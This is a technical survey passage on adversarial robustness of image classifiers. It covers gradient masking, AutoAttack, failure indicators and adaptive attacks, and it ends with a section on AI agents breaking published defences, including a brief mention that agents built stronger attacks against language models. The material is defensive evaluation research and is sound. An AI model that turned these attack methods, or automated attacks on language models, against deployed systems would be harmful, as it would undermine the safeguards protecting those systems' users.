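In their paper on curvature, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues took a ResNet-18 with ordinary training on CIFAR-10 and trained it further on DeepFool adversarial examples. The table gives its accuracy under L-infinity attacks with a budget of 4/255, before and after this further training.

| Attack | Original network | After adversarial fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
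| FGSM | 38.0% | 61.0% |
| DeepFool | 11.0% | 57.5% |
| PGD, 7 steps | 0.5% | 57.2% |
| PGD, 20 steps | 0.2% | 56.9% |

FGSM overstated the original network's robustness by at least 37.8 percentage points, but on the fine-tuned network the gap between FGSM and PGD was only 4.1 points. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues call such networks more robust yet "easier to fool", because an attacker gains little from a complex attack. They attribute the small gap to lower curvature. The eigenvalues of the Hessian, which measure how sharply the loss curves in different directions, were much smaller after fine-tuning.

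The remaining curvature was also less harmful, because the average cosine between the gradient and the most curved direction rose from 0.43 to 0.90. If the loss curves upwards only along the gradient, a signed step lengthens the gradient without turning it, so the signs of its components stay the same. In the earlier example with a curvature of 4, raising the cosine from 0.5 to 0.90 would shorten the step needed along the gradient from 0.73 to 0.54. That is close to the shortest possible change, which would be between 0.50 and 0.52.

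### Training for low curvature

To find out whether low curvature causes robustness or merely accompanies it, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues trained networks to have low curvature without showing them adversarial examples. The sum of the squared eigenvalues of the Hessian H would cover every direction. It equals the average of ‖Hz‖² over random Gaussian directions z, but averaging over many directions takes too much computation. They therefore use one direction per image, the signed gradient, because the loss tends to curve strongly there. Their penalty is

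‖∇L(x + hz) − ∇L(x)‖², where z = sign(∇L(x)) / √d

and h sets how far apart the two gradients are. This measures how much the gradient changes along the path that FGSM takes. An estimate of the total curvature fell during training too, even though the penalty covers only one direction.

With an attack budget of 8/255, the penalty raised a ResNet-18's accuracy under 20-step PGD from zero to 36.3 per cent, compared with 43.7 per cent for adversarial training. The penalty also lowered accuracy without an attack from 94.9 to 81.2 per cent. Low curvature therefore seems to account for much of the benefit of adversarial training, but perhaps not all of it. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues suggest that the rest could come from effects that a quadratic model leaves out, or from poorly chosen settings.

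Unlike GradAlign's penalty, this one also falls if the gradient simply shrinks. Shrinking gradients could have kept PGD from finding adversarial examples, so Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues ran stronger tests on a wider network. Accuracy was 41.4 per cent under 20 steps of PGD, 41.1 per cent under 100 steps, and 44.5 per cent under an attack that estimates the slope from loss values alone. These results are good evidence against gradient masking, but not proof.

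### Measuring linearity over the whole budget

A penalty along one direction can miss a kink that lies in another. Qin, Martens and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness through Local Linearization*, instead look for the point within the budget where a linear prediction of the loss is most wrong:

γ(ε, x) = max |L(x + δ) − L(x) − δ·∇L(x)|, over all δ with ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε

This quantity limits how badly FGSM can do. FGSM maximises the linear prediction of the loss, which is too high by at most γ at FGSM's point and too low by at most γ at the true maximum. If we ignore pixel limits, FGSM's loss is therefore within 2γ of the highest loss in the budget.

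Qin and colleagues measured γ on CIFAR-10 networks during adversarial training with different numbers of PGD steps, at a budget of 8/255. With one or two steps, γ was around 10, and the trained networks had no robustness to a strong attack. With four or more steps, γ was around 0.1, so FGSM would reach a loss within about 0.2 of the maximum, and robust accuracy was about 46 per cent. The γ values, and therefore the 0.2 figure, may be too low, because Qin and colleagues searched for the worst point with a gradient attack, which can miss it.

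They then added γ to the training loss, along with a term that penalises the linear prediction's own size:

L(x) + λ·γ(ε, x) + μ·|δ*·∇L(x)|

Here δ* is the change at which the linear prediction is most wrong, and λ and μ set the strength of the two penalties. Finding δ* takes several gradient steps, but fewer than adversarial training needs. A CIFAR-10 network trained with two steps and only the γ penalty was 44.5 per cent accurate under the strongest attack, while one trained adversarially with two steps had zero accuracy.

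The table compares four ways of training one of the paper's larger CIFAR-10 networks. The weak attack takes 20 signed steps, and the strong attack targets each incorrect class in turn. TRADES balances accuracy against robustness without a linearity penalty.

| Training | No attack | Weak attack | Strong attack | Gap between attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 85.3% | 57.9% | 49.8% | 8.2 points |
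| Curvature penalty | 84.5% | 49.4% | 45.5% | 3.9 points |
| Local linearity penalty | 86.3% | 56.4% | 52.8% | 3.6 points |
| TRADES | 88.1% | 53.0% | 50.5% | 2.5 points |

Adversarial training left the largest gap between FGSM and PGD, so their close agreement on Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues' fine-tuned network may partly reflect the absence of an attack on each rival. Both linearity penalties reduced the gap, but TRADES reduced it further, so a small gap does not require explicit training for linearity.

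On ImageNet, with a budget of 4/255, the local linearity penalty gave a robust accuracy of 47.0 per cent, compared with 39.7 per cent for adversarial training. Training with the penalty took 7 hours instead of 36 on the same hardware. At 16/255, robust accuracy was about 6 per cent with either method, and accuracy without an attack was lower with the penalty (51.2 per cent) than with adversarial training (64.1 per cent).

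### Scores that equal the distance to the boundary

Low curvature makes the gradient a better guide but does not guarantee that it points to the nearest adversarial example. For two classes under the L2 norm, there is a kind of score that does guarantee this. The signed distance function is the distance from x to the decision boundary, positive on one side and negative on the other. Moving a short way can never change this distance by more than the length of the move, and moving straight towards the nearest boundary point reduces it by exactly that length. The steepest way down therefore leads straight to the nearest boundary point, and the gradient has length 1. If f is the signed distance and x has only one nearest boundary point x*, then

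x* = x − f(x) · ∇f(x)

A single evaluation of the score and its gradient thus replaces the whole search.

The formula gives the nearest adversarial example under L2, which lies in the direction of the gradient rather than its sign. Brau, Rossolini and colleagues, in *Robust-by-Design Classification via Unitary-Gradient Neural Networks*, give the example f(x) = ‖x‖ − 1, the signed distance from a circle of radius 1. If the input is (2, 0.1) and the correct class is the region outside the circle, the formula leads to (1.00, 0.05), the nearest boundary point under L2. FGSM lowers both coordinates equally, so it never gets closer than 1.34 to the circle's centre and misses the circle. The nearest adversarial example under L-infinity is (1, 0), at a distance of 1, and reaching it changes the second coordinate by only 0.1. So even when the gradient points exactly to the nearest adversarial example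 under L2, following its sign can fail at every L-infinity budget.

### Unitary-gradient networks

Brau and colleagues prove a partial converse. If the gradient of a smooth score has length 1 throughout a region containing the boundary, the score equals the signed distance near the boundary. They therefore build networks in which the gradient of every margin has length 1 almost everywhere. Each layer has to pass gradients back without changing their length. ReLUs block the gradient when they are off, so the networks use absolute values or units that sort pairs of numbers. The weight matrices before the last layer have perpendicular rows of length 1, and in the last layer the weights of any two classes differ by a vector of length 1.

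With more than two classes, the margin between the predicted class and each other class should equal the distance to the boundary between them. The class with the second-highest score then has the nearest boundary. This was not true of the three-class linear classifier worked by hand, where the boundary with the second-ranked class was farther away than the boundary with the third.

The only smooth functions with a gradient of length 1 everywhere are linear, so a useful network must have kinks. With kinks, the converse no longer guarantees the right direction. For example, a margin with one input could equal 1 at u = 0 and have a slope of −1 there. To the right, it turns upwards at u = 0.5 and never reaches zero. To the left, it rises until u = −0.1 and then falls to zero at u = −1.2. The slope has size 1 everywhere except at the kinks, but the nearest adversarial example is to the left,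 while the formula leads right to u = 1, where the margin is 1.

Brau and colleagues tested how close their networks come to the ideal on CIFAR-10. For each correctly classified image, they divided the margin by the distance to the closest adversarial example that a slow iterative attack could find. The ratio averaged 0.96 on networks with standardised inputs, with pixel limits ignored. The comparison networks were 1-Lipschitz, which means that the score cannot change by more than the distance moved and so gives a guaranteed lower bound on the distance to the boundary. Their bounds averaged only 0.26 to 0.52 of the distance found.

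The ratio also gives information about direction, which Brau and colleagues did not measure separately. Because the gradient has length 1, the rate at which the margin falls along a straight line is the cosine of the angle between the line and the downhill direction. At a ratio of 0.96, this cosine averages at least 0.96 on the way to the adversarial example, equivalent to a steady angle of 16 degrees or less. The gradient at the image itself could still point the wrong way, as it does in the example with one input, where the ratio is 0.83. But at a ratio of 0.96, the gradient could be fully reversed on at most 2 per cent of the path.

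For networks trained on raw pixel values, with the attack kept within the pixel limits, the ratio was about 0.70, compared with 0.34 to 0.58 for the other 1-Lipschitz networks. The score does not account for these limits, which can only increase the distance.

Unitary-gradient networks are less accurate. With standardised inputs, they classified about 72 per cent of images correctly, compared with 76 to 79 per cent for the other 1-Lipschitz networks. When the images were enlarged from 32 to 256 pixels across, they reached 76.8 per cent, or 78.5 per cent with raw inputs. An ordinary ResNet-18 reached 94.9 per cent in Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues' tests.

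### Networks trained with an optimal-transport loss

A network can also learn a gradient of length 1 from its training loss. *Optimal transport* is the problem of moving one distribution onto another over the shortest total distance. For two classes, Serrurier, Mamalet and colleagues (2022), in *On the explainable properties of 1-Lipschitz Neural Networks*, train a 1-Lipschitz network to minimise

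average f on class −1 − average f on class +1 + λ · average max(0, m − y·f(x))

where y is +1 or −1 and the sign of f gives the answer. The first two terms push the average scores of the classes as far apart as possible. Since f cannot rise by more than the distance moved, it does best by rising at the full rate along the paths that carry one class to the other. The last term penalises images whose margin is below m.

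Serrurier and colleagues prove that if the classes are separated by a gap and m is less than twice that gap, the best possible f satisfies the signed-distance formula almost everywhere. The gradient then points both along the transport path and to the nearest adversarial example. They call the resulting attack FGSM, but it follows the gradient itself rather than its sign, because the proof concerns L2 distance.

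The proof applies to the function that minimises the loss, which a trained network only approximates. In a two-dimensional test whose classes were two nested snowflake-shaped curves, the formula's points fell on the learned boundary. For image networks, Serrurier and colleagues show pictures in which following the gradient gradually turns one class into another, but they give no distances or angles to the nearest adversarial examples. They cite an earlier finding that PGD and the Carlini–Wagner attack were equivalent to a gradient step on such networks. *Achieving robustness in classification using optimal transport with hinge regularization* (2020) also reports that successful attacks have to change the image explicitly towards the other class. These results suggest that the gradient points towards the nearest boundary, but they are weaker evidence than Brau and colleagues' ratios.

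The loss in accuracy was small with two classes and larger with many. On photographs of cats and dogs, the network was 96 per cent accurate, compared with 98 per cent for an ordinary network of the same design. On ImageNet it was 67 per cent accurate, compared with 75 per cent, and doubling the number of parameters raised its accuracy to 70 per cent. Training took three to six times as long. The gradient pictures were also less convincing on ImageNet, perhaps because it is hard to define a transport path between every pair of 1,000 classes.

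### Good gradients without robustness

A classifier can have a reliable gradient and still be easy to fool, although most of the networks above are more robust than ordinary ones. FGSM is exact on Goodfellow and colleagues' linear digit classifier and fools it on almost every image. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) makes the same point about guarantees, noting that the distance to a linear classifier's boundary is easy to calculate but may be tiny. Likewise, a 1-Lipschitz network trained without regard to its margins can give correct guarantees for distances that are close to zero.

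*Pay attention to your loss* (2021) proves that, under a mild technical condition, for any two-class classifier there is a 1-Lipschitz score that gives the same answers and has a gradient of length 1 almost everywhere. This score is the signed distance to the classifier's existing boundary. Replacing a fragile classifier's scores with it would make the gradient point to the nearest adversarial example at almost every input, but that example would be as close as before.

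The gradient can also fail to point to the nearest boundary when that boundary is far away. If we stretch the classifier with the kink to ten times its size, the nearest adversarial example moves from 0.38 to 3.8 away, and the signed gradient is still perpendicular to the direction of that example. We cannot stretch an image classifier like this because real images have fixed pixel limits. Experiments would have to determine whether robust image networks can have unreliable gradients.

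*Geometry Is Not Robustness* (Durgule, 2026) compared three small convolutional networks on Fashion-MNIST, which contains greyscale pictures of clothing. One network was trained normally, and the other two were trained on a mixture of original images and 20-step PGD examples, with L-infinity budgets of 0.1 and 0.2. The table gives their accuracy under 20-step PGD with three random restarts.

| Training | No attack | Budget 0.1 | Budget 0.2 |
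|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 91.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| PGD at 0.1 | 86.0% | 73.0% | 8.4% |
| PGD at 0.2 | 84.4% | 75.3% | 68.2% |

Durgule also measured the cosine between the gradients at successive PGD steps, using 3,000 correctly classified images per network and an attack budget of 0.1. At the first step, the cosine averaged 0.758 for the network trained at 0.1 and 0.198 for the network trained at 0.2. The gradient therefore changed direction more in the more robust network, and Durgule concludes that strong robustness does not require consistently high alignment.

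Durgule contrasts the cosines, which come from attacks at a budget of 0.1, with the 60-point difference in robust accuracy at a budget of 0.2. At 0.1, the two networks' robust accuracy differs by only 2.3 points. The fairer reading is that two networks can be about equally robust with very different gradient alignment, which still supports the conclusion.

The cosine also compares successive gradients, starting from a random point, and does not measure the angle to the nearest adversarial example. Durgule did not run AutoAttack, so some of the 68.2 per cent could be due to gradient masking. The same doubt applies to Sivashankar and Selvam's finding on CIFAR-10. Durgule offers a more benign explanation, that training at the larger budget flattens the loss near the image and PGD settles on a steady direction only after leaving this flat region. The cosine did rise in later steps, as it would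 under this explanation, but it could also rise if PGD were leaving a region near the image where the gradient is distorted.

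## Defences that gradient attacks made look stronger than they were

When an attack finds no adversarial example for an image, the evaluator counts that image as robust. Accuracy under attack is therefore only an upper bound on robust accuracy, and a misleading gradient makes the bound looser. Suppose a classifier labels 90 per cent of images correctly without an attack and 60 per cent under PGD. Its robust accuracy is 60 per cent if PGD found an adversarial example wherever there was one, but only 30 per cent if PGD succeeded on just half of the correctly labelled images that have one.

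On small networks, a complete verifier can count the images for which PGD failed to find an existing adversarial example, as in Tjeng and colleagues' experiments. Researchers usually discover that they have overestimated a larger network's robustness only when someone runs a better attack.

### Nine defences from one conference

Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, re-examined nine defences accepted at ICLR 2018, a machine-learning conference. The defences were said, without formal proofs, to withstand an attacker with full access to the network. Seven of the nine relied on obfuscated gradients, meaning gradient masking caused by the defence's design. The adversarially trained Inception v3 network instead learned its misleading gradient during training. Athalye and colleagues distinguish three kinds of obfuscated gradients.

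Shattered gradients are missing or wrong, usually because part of the defence has no useful derivative. Thermometer encoding, for example, replaces each pixel's brightness with a row of ones and zeros, so that 0.66 becomes 1111110000 on a ten-level scale. A tiny change in brightness usually leaves this code unchanged, so the slope is zero. The sign of zero is zero, so FGSM would not change the image. Athalye and colleagues ran the encoding as usual to get the network's answer, but replaced it with a smooth ramp when they computed the gradient. If a defence makes only slight changes to the image, as JPEG compression does, an attacker can compute the gradient as if it made none.

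Stochastic gradients come from defences that make random choices each time they classify an image. The attacker can average the gradient over many draws. Suppose the noise in a pixel's slope is Gaussian, with a standard deviation five times the average slope. A single draw gives the right sign 58 per cent of the time, an average of ten draws 74 per cent, and an average of 100 draws 98 per cent. One such defence is stochastic activation pruning, which its developers had tested only with a single gradient step. Athalye and colleagues reduced its accuracy on CIFAR-10 to zero by averaging ten draws at every step of an iterative attack.

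Exploding and vanishing gradients occur when a defence passes the image through a long chain of computations. The gradient is the product of the slopes along the chain, so 100 slopes of 0.8 multiply to about two ten-billionths, and 100 slopes of 1.2 to about 80 million. PixelDefend, which uses a generative model to replace the input with a more probable image nearby, has this problem. Athalye and colleagues avoided it by approximating the gradient instead of computing it through the whole chain.

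The table compares the accuracies in the original papers with those under the new attacks, for an L-infinity budget of 0.031, or about 8/255.

| Defence | Dataset | Original evaluation | New attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding | CIFAR-10 | 50% | 0% |
| Thermometer encoding with adversarial training | CIFAR-10 | 80% | 30% |
| Random resizing and padding | ImageNet | 32.8% | 0% |
| PixelDefend | CIFAR-10 | 46% | 9% |

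The new attacks completely defeated six of the seven defences. The seventh, Defense-GAN, kept 55 per cent accuracy on MNIST. The two defences without obfuscated gradients, by Mądry and colleagues and by Na and colleagues, both used adversarial training. Athalye and colleagues could not disprove either paper's claims.

Mądry and colleagues' network was 47 per cent accurate at the same budget, so adding thermometer encoding to adversarial training reduced robustness. Athalye and colleagues attribute this to training against a weak attack.

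### AutoAttack

Designing a new attack for every defence takes time and expertise. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) therefore combines four attacks into AutoAttack, a standard test with no settings to tune. An image counts as robust only if all four attacks fail.

Two of the attacks use Auto-PGD (APGD), the refined version of PGD that did well in AttackBench. Its initial step size is twice the budget. At set points, it halves the step size and returns to the best point so far if fewer than three quarters of the recent steps raised the loss, or if the best loss has stopped improving. This corrects for a badly chosen step size, which can make ordinary PGD fail.

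One version of the APGD attack maximises cross-entropy. If there are only two classes and the correct one scores 20 points higher, the cross-entropy gradient is about two billionths of the size of the gradient of the margin between the two scores. A signed attack uses only the sign of each gradient entry, so the small size does no harm until the computer rounds entries to zero. On one CIFAR-10 network, rounding set almost every entry to zero and PGD became ineffective. Dividing all the scores by a constant, which doesn't change the network's predicted classes, made the attack effective again.

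The other APGD attack uses a loss that does not depend on the scale of the scores:

−(score of correct class − best other score) / (highest score − third-highest score)

This loss is −0.5 in the three-class linear example, where the scores were 2, 1 and 0. Halving all three scores leaves the loss unchanged, whereas it reversed one of FGSM's signs. AutoAttack uses a version of this loss to target each of the nine highest-scoring wrong classes in turn, which covers every wrong class on CIFAR-10. Targeting specific classes lowered the measured accuracy of a network by Kim and Wang from 48.4 to 35.9 per cent.

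The third attack, FAB, uses the gradients of the scores instead of the loss. The fourth, Square Attack, makes random changes and keeps those that help. It uses no gradients, so it can succeed where gradients are useless.

Changing the loss lowered accuracy more than adjusting the step size did. Across 43 networks trained for L-infinity robustness, replacing the best version of PGD with APGD, both using cross-entropy, lowered average accuracy from 54.8 to 54.0 per cent. Replacing cross-entropy with the scale-free loss lowered it further to 48.5 per cent, even though the attack didn't target specific wrong classes.

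Croce and Hein used AutoAttack to test 49 networks without random components. For all but one, it gave a lower accuracy than the original paper had reported. The drop was more than 10 percentage points for 13 networks and more than 30 points for eight of them. The exception was Qin and colleagues' network with the local linearity penalty. AutoAttack's figure for it was 0.03 points higher than theirs, which came from an attack that used 180 restarts and much more computation.

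The next table shows five of the CIFAR-10 networks, with budgets of about 8/255. They are one by Mądry and colleagues, two by Wang and Zhang, one by Pang and colleagues, and a k-winners-take-all network by Xiao and colleagues.

| Network | Reported | APGD, cross-entropy | APGD, scale-free loss | FAB | Square Attack | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mądry and colleagues | 47.0% | 44.8% | 44.3% | 44.8% | 53.1% | 44.0% |
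| Wang and Zhang, network A | 58.6% | 59.1% | 33.6% | 31.2% | 64.2% | 29.4% |
| Wang and Zhang, network B | 66.9% | 69.6% | 29.7% | 29.1% | 66.8% | 26.9% |
| Pang and colleagues | 31.4% | 89.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 35.8% | 0.0% |
| k-winners-take-all | 52.4% | 40.0% | 32.3% | 79.3% | 20.4% | 18.5% |

On Mądry and colleagues' network, the three gradient-based attacks give estimates of robust accuracy within half a point of each other. On each of the other networks, at least one attack gives an estimate that is far too high, though not always the same attack. The estimate using cross-entropy was 89 points too high on Pang and colleagues' network, and FAB did not fool the k-winners-take-all network on any image. The estimate using the scale-free loss was never more than 12 points above that of the best single attack on any network Croce and Hein tested.

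AutoAttack's estimates can also be nearly exact. For one MNIST network trained for provable robustness, AutoAttack estimated robust accuracy at 93.96 per cent, and a formal proof guaranteed at least 93.32 per cent, so the true figure lies between the two.

### Checks for a misleading gradient

Even without knowing the true robust accuracy, an evaluator can look for signs that an attack is failing. Athalye and colleagues list five, most of which could not occur if the attack were finding the best change within its budget.

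An iterative attack can reach every point that a single step can, so it should do at least as well. If FGSM succeeds on more images than PGD, then PGD is probably stuck at a local maximum. A defence can still look stronger than it is when PGD does better than FGSM or when the two do equally well. PGD did far better on the adversarially trained Inception v3 and the collapsed CIFAR-10 networks, and the two attacks did equally well in the two-class example with the kink.

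If transfer attacks or gradient-free attacks do better than direct ones, the gradient is probably misleading, as it was on the adversarially trained Inception v3. Transfer attacks also did better in the original evaluation of thermometer encoding with adversarial training, where they lowered accuracy to 67 per cent while the direct attack left it at 80 per cent.

The size of the difference is a poor guide to the size of the overestimate. On Wang and Zhang's network B, Square Attack beat APGD with cross-entropy by only 3 points, yet the cross-entropy figure was at least 42 points too high. On network A, Square Attack did worse than APGD with cross-entropy, so comparing the two would not have exposed the overestimate of about 30 points.

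In the same comparison, on eight of Croce and Hein's nine MNIST networks, Square Attack gave a lower accuracy than all three gradient-based attacks, by 0.6 to 5.6 points. The eight included Mądry and colleagues' PGD-trained network, which researchers generally trust. Gradient masking is thus often a matter of degree, and a small amount does not make a defence worthless.

A cruder test is to sample 100,000 or more random points within the budget. If any of them is an adversarial example that a gradient attack missed, something is wrong with the attack. But random changes to a CIFAR-10 image almost never point in nearly the same direction as the signed gradient, so failing to find an adversarial example this way is very weak evidence of robustness.

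Attacks should also succeed more often as the budget grows, and always succeed when it is unlimited. With pixel values between 0 and 1, an L-infinity budget of 0.5 lets an attacker turn every image the same uniform grey. The classifier must give all these grey images the same label, so with ten equally common classes its robust accuracy cannot exceed 10 per cent. A higher figure means that the attack has failed. Some collapsed networks fail this test under FGSM, with lower accuracy at 2/255 than at 6/255. The example with the kink passes it, since a large enough step along the signed gradient reaches the boundary, though not at its nearest point.

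Random restarts are not on Athalye and colleagues' list, but Tramèr and colleagues' random-step attack shows why they are useful. If restarts raise the success rate a lot, success depends on where the attack begins, and further restarts will probably find more adversarial examples. A small gain is much weaker evidence that further restarts would fail. If each start has a 1 per cent chance of success on an image, ten starts will miss the adversarial example 90 per cent of the time, and 100 starts will miss it 37 per cent of the time.

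### Indicators of attack failure

These comparisons show that something has gone wrong, but they often don't show what. *Indicators of Attack Failure* (Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues, 2021) instead examines how an attack behaves as it runs. It defines six indicators and matches each with a fix.

| Indicator | What triggers it | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| Unavailable gradients | The gradient is zero or computing it causes an error | Approximate the part without a useful derivative |
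| Unstable predictions | The loss changes by 10% or more on average within a tiny distance of the image | Average the gradient over random changes |
| Silent success | The attack passes through an adversarial example but returns a later point that is not one | Return the best point found |
| Incomplete optimisation | The best loss is still improving noticeably in the last ten steps | Take more steps or change their size |
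| Transfer failure | The attack fools a simplified stand-in but not the full defence | Attack the full defence |
| Unconstrained attack failure | The attack fails even with an unlimited budget | Change the loss |

Silent success is a programming error that Pintor and colleagues found in the PGD code of the four most widely used attack libraries. It inflates robust accuracy just as gradient problems do, although it is unrelated to the network's gradient.

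They tested the indicators on defences that other researchers had already shown to be weaker than reported, with 100 test images for each. An ensemble of networks by Pang and colleagues was 48 per cent accurate under ten steps of PGD. The incomplete-optimisation indicator was active on every image, and accuracy fell to zero with 100 steps. For a k-winners-take-all network, averaging gradients, fixing the code and adding steps lowered accuracy from 67 to 9 per cent.

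The original evaluation of a defence based on JPEG compression ran DeepFool on the undefended network and tested the resulting images on the defended one. DeepFool stops just past the decision boundary, so a slight change to the image can bring it back to the correct side. Pintor and colleagues replaced DeepFool with an attack designed to produce confident mistakes and account for the compression, and accuracy fell from 74 to 1 per cent. The nearest adversarial example for one classifier may therefore work poorly against another.

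An attack can fail without triggering any of the six indicators. In the example with the kink, PGD has a non-zero gradient, a steady loss close to the input and a stable endpoint. It attacks the actual classifier, never passes through an adversarial example, and succeeds if the budget is unlimited. It still misses the adversarial example within a budget of 0.4. Pintor and colleagues compare their method to software testing, which can find known kinds of bugs but cannot prove that a program has none.

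The indicators' warnings can also be hard to interpret. Two versions of APGD triggered the unconstrained-failure indicator on all six recent robust networks that Pintor and colleagues tested. With no limit on perturbation size, the attack still failed on two to five of the ten images checked for five of the networks, and on all ten for the sixth. They conclude that all six evaluations are unreliable. That seems too strong for the first five, because an attack without a limit can get stuck far from the image even if it works well within 8/255. The result is a good reason to try another loss, but it does not show how far the published accuracies would fall.

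### Attacks designed for the defence

An adaptive attack is designed after the defence is complete, using everything known about how it works. Athalye and colleagues argue that anyone proposing a defence must attempt one, mainly because a single successful attack disproves a claim of robustness, while the defender has to show that no attack within the stated limits can succeed. A fixed set of attacks covers only the weaknesses its designers had in mind, and a new defence may cause gradients to fail in some other way.

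Several of Pintor and colleagues' results support this. A defence that randomly transforms the image was 12 per cent accurate under both versions of APGD, and its accuracy fell to zero once the attack averaged over the transformations. On a defence that detects and rejects adversarial examples, accuracy was 68 per cent under attacks using the scale-free loss and 1 per cent under the repaired attack. The scale-free loss had been the most reliable in Croce and Hein's tests, but attacks using it could not get past the rejection step. These tests used only parts of AutoAttack, so the full set might have done better.

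The quality of an adaptive attack depends on the person who designs it, and defenders have little incentive to break their own work. Pintor and colleagues report that 13 defences published after a set of evaluation guidelines appeared in 2019 were still less robust than claimed. They also point out that judging whether an attack is truly adaptive has mostly been subjective. A fixed test such as AutoAttack is much easier to repeat and compare, but Croce and Hein, who developed it, recommend it only as a minimum.

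An evaluator with several attacks should use the most successful one for each image. Suppose a classifier is right on every unperturbed image, and two attacks each fool it on a different 40 per cent of them. Reporting either attack alone gives a robust accuracy of 60 per cent, while combining them gives 20 per cent.

### Evaluation in 2026

AutoAttack is still the usual starting point. RobustBench, a public ranking of defended classifiers, uses it for every entry. The ranking also lists the lowest accuracy anyone has found for each network, as *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022) describes. Many researchers add a gradient-free attack. In *Adversarial Robustness of Kernel Machines*, Yadav, Ghosh and colleagues (2026) checked for gradient masking in classifiers that compare an input with the training examples. They used AutoAttack and SPSA,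 which estimates slopes from the loss at nearby points.

On good adversarially trained networks, ordinary PGD now overestimates robustness only slightly. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (Reznik, Sipper and colleagues, 2026) lists accuracies for four ImageNet networks at a budget of 4/255, all measured on the same 1,000 images.

| Network | No attack | PGD, 100 steps | AutoAttack |
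|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-101 | 71.0% | 46.5% | 42.2% |
| ViT-B/16 | 74.7% | 52.2% | 49.7% |
| ConvNeXt-L | 78.8% | 61.7% | 60.1% |
| Swin-L | 79.7% | 63.9% | 62.3% |

If neither attack corrects the networks' mistakes, PGD missed between 9 and 15 per cent of the images that AutoAttack showed to be vulnerable. The true percentages could be higher, because AutoAttack can also miss vulnerable images.

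Researchers still disagree about some defences, such as the TRADES training method. *AUTO-ART* (Talluri, 2026) cites a 2025 finding by Li and colleagues that TRADES can cause gradient masking with certain batch sizes, learning rates and weights on robustness. This finding does not make every TRADES network suspect. In Croce and Hein's tests, AutoAttack lowered the accuracy of the original CIFAR-10 network from 56.4 to 53.1 per cent, about the same drop as for Mądry and colleagues' network. The overestimate of robustness seems to depend on the training settings, so evaluators need to check each network separately.

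Defences that clean the input with a diffusion model, an image generator that removes noise step by step, have had larger problems. According to Talluri, their apparent robustness collapsed once attackers computed the gradient correctly through all the steps and sampled enough of the randomness. Taking a majority vote over several runs did not prevent this. These failures combine long computations and random choices, two of the problems that Athalye and colleagues described in 2018.

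Talluri also reports that an attack designed for imbalanced gradients beat AutoAttack on 16 of 20 defended networks, so AutoAttack's four methods evidently do not fully cover this problem. In Ma and colleagues' example of imbalanced gradients, the correct class's score led the attack away from the adversarial example.

Automatic screening could make such problems easier to find. Talluri's software runs quick tests for gradient masking before the slower attacks, and 92 per cent of its warnings on CIFAR-10 networks were correct. That figure does not measure how many masked networks the software missed, which matters more to someone deciding whether to trust a high robust accuracy.

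### Re-evaluation by AI agents

Breaking a published defence means reading its code, working out why existing attacks fail and writing a better attack. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues, 2025) tested whether AI agents could do this. It contains 51 defence implementations from real research code and 24 simplified ones from a self-study course. For each defence, the agent has to produce adversarial versions of 1,000 images. Anyone can check whether the attack worked by running the classifier on those images.

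The best combination of agents broke 87 per cent of the course exercises but only 37 per cent of the real defences. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 alone broke 79 per cent of the exercises and 30 per cent of the real defences. The older Claude Sonnet 3.5 broke 75 per cent of the exercises but only 13 per cent of the real defences.

An early version of the benchmark shows where agents got stuck, because Carlini and colleagues divided the task into four steps: run the classifier, make it differentiable, attack it with FGSM and extend the attack to PGD. The FGSM step tested whether the gradient was a useful direction at all. Of the 51 real defences, Claude Sonnet 3.7 got 31 running and made 22 differentiable. Its FGSM attack worked on 13 and its PGD attack on 11.

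When FGSM failed, the gradient was nonzero but useless for finding adversarial examples. In one case, the agent had written a substitute gradient that returned the sum of the pixels. When PGD failed because of obfuscated gradients, the agent never found the right fix. Old software was another obstacle, as no model broke any of the 16 defences written in the first version of TensorFlow, a machine-learning library.

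The benchmark's main score counts a defence as broken when its accuracy under attack is less than half its accuracy without one. Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network is 87.1 per cent accurate without an attack and 44.0 per cent accurate under AutoAttack, so it would narrowly avoid counting as broken. Even a perfect attacker might therefore score less than 100 per cent if some of the defences are genuinely robust. The threshold also ignores smaller overestimates, such as a claimed accuracy under attack of 60 per cent that should be 50.

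These results come from models released by mid-2025, so they probably understate what agents can do at the end of 2026. *Claudini* (2026) reports that agents developed attacks that outperformed more than 30 existing methods against language models. Image defences pose different problems, so the benchmark would have to be run again to show whether agents can now repair a misleading gradient without help.
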